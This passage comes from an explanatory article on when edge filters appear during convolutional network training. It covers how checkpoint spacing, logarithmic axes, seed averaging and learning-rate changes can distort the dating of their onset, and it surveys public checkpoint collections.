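| Higher-order structure (Ingrosso and Goldt) | Local filters | Local filters only after the network has learned from correlations |
| ICA (Ricci and colleagues) | Gabor filters | A search period that grows with the number of inputs |
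| Low-degree filtering (Dandi and colleagues) | Colour and edge filters | The number of training images each feature needs |

Chowers and Weiss's formula contains a step count, but they chose the count that best fitted each trained network, so it can't be used to predict when a real network reaches that state.

The ICA theory comes closer to predicting when edge filters appear, because it gives the number of samples an algorithm needs to find any trace of a non-Gaussian pattern. In a simplified model with d inputs and a single hidden pattern, ordinary gradient descent on one sample at a time needs roughly d³ samples. An AlexNet filter has 363 inputs, so d³ is about 48 million. AlexNet reaches that number after about 120 steps if each patch counts as a sample, or about 370,000 steps if each photograph does. The observed rise in kurtosis occurs between these two points. The theory doesn't predict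 where in this range the filters should appear, because patches from one photograph are too alike to count as independent and real images contain many patterns.

Low-degree filtering also predicts how many images are needed for features to become stable, rather than how many training steps. In a three-layer fully connected version of the model, features became stable close to the predicted numbers of images. Converting those numbers into steps would require a further assumption about how much a network learns from repeated images.

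Predictions about relative timing are easier to test. In the formula for pixel correlations, a pattern approaches its final strength in a time inversely proportional to its variance, λ². Edges should therefore develop about three times as fast as lines in the three-pixel example. Researchers could measure both variances in CIFAR-10 patches before training, use them to predict the ratio of training steps that 3×3 filters need to develop edges and lines, and then check whether the filters match it.

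## How does the spacing of checkpoints change the answer?

If a network has no edge filters at one checkpoint and has them at the next, those checkpoints show only that the filters formed somewhere in between. Researchers will miss any structure that forms and disappears between two checkpoints. Wide spacing is a particular problem for edge filters because the best available estimates place their formation so early, possibly a few hundred steps into training on CIFAR-10 and between 1,000 and 10,000 steps on ImageNet.

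### One ring, five schedules

Suppose a ring of edge filters is present from step 300 to step 499, absent from 500 to 1,499, and present again from 1,500 onward. These are the dates that Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson gave for colour CIFAR-10, treated as exact. Researchers who saved the network at different intervals would tell different stories about it:

| Saved every | Ring visible at | Apparent history |
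|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 300, 400, then from 1,500 | Appears, breaks apart, returns |
| 250 steps | From 1,500 | Appears once, between 1,250 and 1,500 |
| 403 steps (one epoch) | 403, then from 1,612 | Appears, breaks apart, returns |
| 500 steps | From 1,500 | Appears once, between 1,000 and 1,500 |
| 1,000 steps | From 2,000 | Appears once, between 1,000 and 2,000 |

Saving once per epoch catches the early ring only because step 403 happens to fall inside it. Saving every 250 steps misses it, even though the checkpoints are closer together, because steps 250 and 500 fall on either side. If the ring started at a random step relative to the schedule, the chance of catching a ring that lasts 200 steps would be 200 divided by the number of steps between checkpoints, or 80% for 250 steps, about 50% for 403 and 20% for 1,000.

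A researcher who saved a checkpoint every 500 steps would conclude that the ring first appeared between steps 1,000 and 1,500. The ring had appeared and disappeared earlier, and it returned during that interval. Dating a change to the interval between two checkpoints assumes that the change happened only once.

Wide spacing can also hide the effect of choosing one definition of appearance over another. *LensLapse* (2026) describes a browser tool for exploring language model checkpoints, with one view that colours each cell by when it first gives the finished model's prediction. A first-time rule like this dates the ring to step 300, while a rule that requires the ring to last dates it to step 1,500. With checkpoints every 500 steps, both rules give 1,500, so the researcher would have no reason to think the choice matters.

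When a study dates a detector's onset to the first checkpoint where its score exceeds a threshold, closely spaced checkpoints make false onsets more likely. Suppose an untrained network's score exceeds the threshold by chance at 1% of checkpoints. If the checkpoints were independent, the chance of at least one false onset would be 10% over ten checkpoints and 63% over a hundred. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real figures would be lower, but a study with closely spaced checkpoints still needs to require the score to stay above the threshold for a set number of training steps. It then can't report structures that last for fewer steps than that.

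### Dates from a handful of pictures

The first pictures from Zeiler and Fergus come after one epoch, or about 10,200 steps, and the longest gap between later ones is about 244,000 steps. The first picture might look the same whether edge filters formed in 100 steps or 9,000. The finding that the lower layers converge "within a few epochs" therefore doesn't show whether the onset was sudden or gradual.

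Their figure of 40 to 50 epochs for the upper layers has a similar weakness. Readers can't check the upper end of that range because the published pictures skip from epoch 40 to epoch 64.

Other studies use even fewer checkpoints. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) compares the filters of a ResNet-18 at epochs 0, 3 and 20. The filters changed much more in the first three epochs than in the following seventeen, which supports the paper's conclusion that feature learning happens early. But with no checkpoint between epochs 0 and 3, we can't tell whether the change took ten steps or all three epochs.

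Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, show the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 at epochs 13, 42 and 1,000 of training on CIFAR-10, with no significant change between them. This network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so its edge filters had probably formed before the first epoch. The pictures therefore can't show when the filters appeared.

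When Frankle and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, its gradients were very large for the first ten steps, shrank to a minimum at around step 200, then grew again and leveled off by step 500. A researcher who saved checkpoints only at the end of each 400-step epoch would miss both the large early gradients and the minimum.

### Sudden on one axis, gradual on another

Even with enough checkpoints, the choice of axis can make the same curve look sudden or gradual. On a linear axis, every step takes up the same width. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase in the number of steps does. The table gives the width of three changes in a run of 450,000 steps, which is about 90 epochs of ImageNet at 256 images per batch:

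| Change | Steps it takes | Share of linear axis | Share of logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From step 10 to 1,000 | 990 | 0.2% | 35% |
| From step 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 2% | 18% |
| From step 300,000 to 309,000 | 9,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

Logarithmic plots make early changes look gradual and late ones look sudden. The first change looks like a vertical jump on the linear axis but a long rise on the logarithmic one. The other two changes take the same number of steps as each other, but the earlier one looks nearly 80 times as wide on the logarithmic axis.

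The ring on MNIST is a real example. By the criterion of Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, the first layer moved from the dispersed to the condensed state between steps 100 and 500. That interval takes up 4% of a linear axis covering their 10,000-step run, but 35% of a logarithmic axis starting at their first checkpoint, step 100.

It's more informative to report the number of steps between 10% and 90% of the total rise, along with the gap between checkpoints. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, we know only that it took no longer than the gap between them. Calling a rise "sudden" also requires a comparison, such as with how quickly the network learned the task. On MNIST, accuracy rose rapidly until about step 1,000, so the ring's 400-step transition was faster than learning in general, but not dramatically.

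### Averaging over seeds

Suppose ten networks each acquire edge filters in a single step, the first at step 300, the second at step 600, and so on up to step 3,000. Their average score rises by a tenth every 300 steps, so with widely spaced checkpoints the average seems to climb steadily over 2,700 steps, even though each network changed abruptly.

If every run follows the same curve and only its date differs, the spreads combine in a simple way:

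```
(spread of average curve)² = (spread within a run)² + (spread of onset dates)²
```

Spread here is a standard deviation in steps. If the rise within each run has a spread of 50 steps and the onset dates have a spread of 800, the average curve has a spread of 802. If the rise within each run were five times as slow, the average curve would have a spread of 838. When onset dates vary this much, an average over seeds therefore shows almost nothing about how abruptly a single network changes. Plotting each run separately solves the problem, as does aligning the curves at their midpoints before averaging.

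Pooling filters for the ring test can also make the onset look too early. For the first layer on CIFAR-10, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues kept only the densest 1,612 of the filters from 60 networks. Nine networks contain 1,728 filters, so in the extreme case, nine networks with only edge filters could supply almost every point in the analysis while the other 51 had no edge filters. The pooled ring would then appear once the fastest networks had acquired edge filters, before a typical network had.

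### Gradual according to a course, sharp according to a paper

A course page from Bau Lab, a university research group, gives edge detectors in convolutional networks as an example of a simple feature that emerges gradually, unlike induction heads in language models, which it describes as emerging in a phase transition. The page cites studies for its two examples of sudden emergence but none for edge detectors. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues report a sharp topological phase transition in the arrangement of filters, although their own evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests a slower change.

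Both descriptions could be correct, because individual filters could become more edge-like gradually while a measure of the whole population changes abruptly. In the CIFAR-10 analysis, for example, a first layer with three long-lived loops and a fourth with a lifetime of 0.131 doesn't count as condensed. If the fourth loop's lifetime shrinks to 0.129, just below the cut-off, the layer counts as condensed, although the filters have hardly changed.

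The case for a sharp transition on MNIST also rests on few checkpoints. The first was saved at step 100, where the dispersed state ended, so that state has only one barcode. The transition has four, at steps 200, 300, 400 and 500. These are enough to show that the barcodes changed quickly after step 100, but not that they were stable before it, which a sharp transition also requires.

The course's advice for recognising a phase transition is stricter than its table. The course tells students to look for a rapid change in the measure, related measures that change at the same time, and a qualitative difference between before and after. It also tells them to check whether the transition happens at a similar point in different seeds. The average edge share of each network's filters could be used for this last check because, unlike a pooled barcode, it is computed from one network at a time.

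### When the learning rate changes

A cut in the learning rate can produce a jump that looks like the onset of a detector. Suppose a 3×3 filter is the sum of a fixed edge pattern and random noise, each with an energy of 1, and the noise is spread evenly over the eight dimensions of mean-centred filters. The two edge dimensions hold a quarter of the noise, so the filter's edge share is 1.25/2, or 63%.

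When the weights hover around a minimum during training, the noise energy is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Dividing the rate by ten reduces the noise energy to 0.1 and raises the edge share to 1.025/1.1, or 93%. A researcher using a threshold of 80% would conclude that the edge detector appeared when the learning rate was cut, although the edge pattern did not change.

Zeiler and Fergus lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving, but their training details don't include the epochs at which they did so. A layer may therefore seem to settle partly because its updates became smaller. Other changes to the training procedure can have similar effects. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), a thesis that tracks weight changes by layer on CIFAR-100, reports the largest change in the first epoch. Training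 also switched from altered copies of the images to the originals after epoch 156, so a jump in a measure at that point could easily be due to the switch.

Many networks also begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) avoids this confounder in the Pythia language models by using only checkpoints from step 2,000 onward, after a warm-up of 1,430 steps. Starting that late could discard the period in which edge filters form. It would be better to train one set of networks at a constant learning rate, or to move the scheduled change in learning rate to a different step and see whether the jump in the detector measure moves with it.

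### A better schedule

A common recommendation is to space checkpoints logarithmically, for example at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This covers the earliest steps closely and needs few files. A run of 450,000 steps would then have 21 checkpoints, including the untrained and final networks. Saving all of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 at each checkpoint would take less than 1 GB in total, at four bytes per weight.

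However, this schedule would miss the early ring in the worked example. Steps 256 and 512 fall on either side of it, and the ring would first be visible at step 2,048. A doubling schedule is certain to catch a structure only if the structure lasts until twice the step at which it began, so a ring that begins at step 300 would have to last until step 600. Multiplying the step number by 1.5 each time would guarantee catching a ring that lasts from step 300 to step 500, but would require about a dozen more checkpoints.

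Saving more checkpoints around detected changes helps but doesn't fully solve this problem. A researcher who saw the ring only at step 2,048 would add checkpoints between 1,024 and 2,048 and correctly date its return to step 1,500. They would still miss its first appearance, because the coarse schedule gave them no reason to look earlier.

For the first layer, there is a simpler solution, which is to save it at every step. The first layer of a standard ResNet for ImageNet has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels in three colours:

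```
64 × 7 × 7 × 3    = 9,408 weights
9,408 × 4 bytes   = about 38 KB per step
38 KB × 450,000   = about 17 GB for 90 epochs
```

Saving all the weights of a ResNet-18 at every step would take about 20 TB, more than a thousand times as much as saving only the first layer. The first layers of the small CIFAR-10 networks in the ring studies would need even less storage. Each has 1,728 weights, so recording them for all 60 networks at every one of 20,000 steps would take about 8 GB. These records would show directly whether the filters formed edges at step 300, lost them by step 500, or did neither.

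Computing a barcode at every step would be slow, but a simple measure such as edge share takes only a few multiplications per filter. A researcher could calculate edge share at every step, then use the ring test wherever it changes. This works for edge detectors in the first layer. Comparing them with texture detectors in the third layer would also require saving the layers in between and any stored normalisation values, because a texture test runs images through the network.

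Saving in short bursts is a compromise for whole networks. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), which trains a model to generate network weights, describes saving a network during the first 100 steps of every epoch. In the worked example, the second burst would run from step 404 to step 503. Its checkpoints would show the ring and the exact step at which it breaks, but not its appearance at step 300.

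If researchers saved the optimiser's state along with the weights, others can later fill a gap between checkpoints by restarting training from the earlier one. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a standard for classifying how open a released model is, requires both the weights and the optimiser's state for its highest class. The requirement covers "key intermediate stages" of training, which leaves the interval to the developer. A restarted run follows the original closely only if it uses the same images in the same order, and even then small rounding differences can make the two runs diverge.

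### Which public checkpoints could help

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that public suites of models made systematic studies of training possible. Its main example is Pythia, whose language models each have 154 checkpoints: one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, and 11 more spaced closely together early in training. No known public collection of convolutional image classifiers has early checkpoints spaced as closely.

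Two collections include classifiers saved during training. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) contains convolutional networks trained on eight image datasets. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) contains ResNets and vision transformers. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) covers only transformers, and *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) covers models that learn from images and captions, so both serve as comparisons.

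| Collection | Networks | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Schürholt and colleagues, 2022 | About 50,000 small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s | Before training and after every epoch |
| Schürholt and colleagues, 2025 | About 1,800 ResNets and vision transformers | Multiple epochs, about 30 per network |
| *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* | 250 vision transformers | Several numbered checkpoints |
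| *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* | Image and caption models | Intermediate checkpoints |

The 2022 collection is the most useful for edge filters because it includes the untrained weights and up to 1,000 seeds with otherwise identical settings. Its checkpoints, saved once per epoch, are too far apart to show whether a single network changes suddenly within an epoch, but they can show how much the onset varies between networks. If 300 of 1,000 networks pass an edge threshold by the end of the first epoch and 900 by the end of the second, the onset times are spread over more than one epoch. If all 1,000 pass during the first, the onset times agree to within an epoch, which is still a long interval for filters that might form in a few hundred steps.

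The small networks have three convolutional layers but fewer than 3,000 weights in total, so they may learn few recognisable edge filters. The ResNet-18s are more realistic, but their learning rate rises and then falls during training, which makes it hard to tell whether a layer has settled or is just receiving smaller updates.

The 2025 collection mostly uses "phase" to mean a region of training settings, such as network width and the amount of noise in the updates, that produces qualitatively different finished networks from other regions. Researchers move a network from one phase to another by changing a setting and training it again, so the collection is mostly not about sudden changes during training, as its title might suggest. Its checkpoints could still help researchers find out whether those settings affect when edge filters appear.

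The caption-trained models come from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. Its *Open-ψ (Open-Sci)* page lists models with intermediate checkpoints. One of LAION's earlier transformers has checkpoints from epoch 0 to epoch 65. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) used them in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* to show that the model's agreement with human judgements of image quality peaked in the early epochs and then declined. Some of LAION's newer models used a constant learning rate, which would remove changes in learning rate as a confounder.

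Storage is the main obstacle to releasing more checkpoints. In a reply in *Will additional CLIP-ViT checkpoints for different samples-seen scales be released?*, LAION put the total size of its intermediate checkpoints at up to 500 TB. Developers who can't publish the whole network at every checkpoint could still publish the first layer, which is usually a tiny fraction of the network and is what researchers need to date edge filters.
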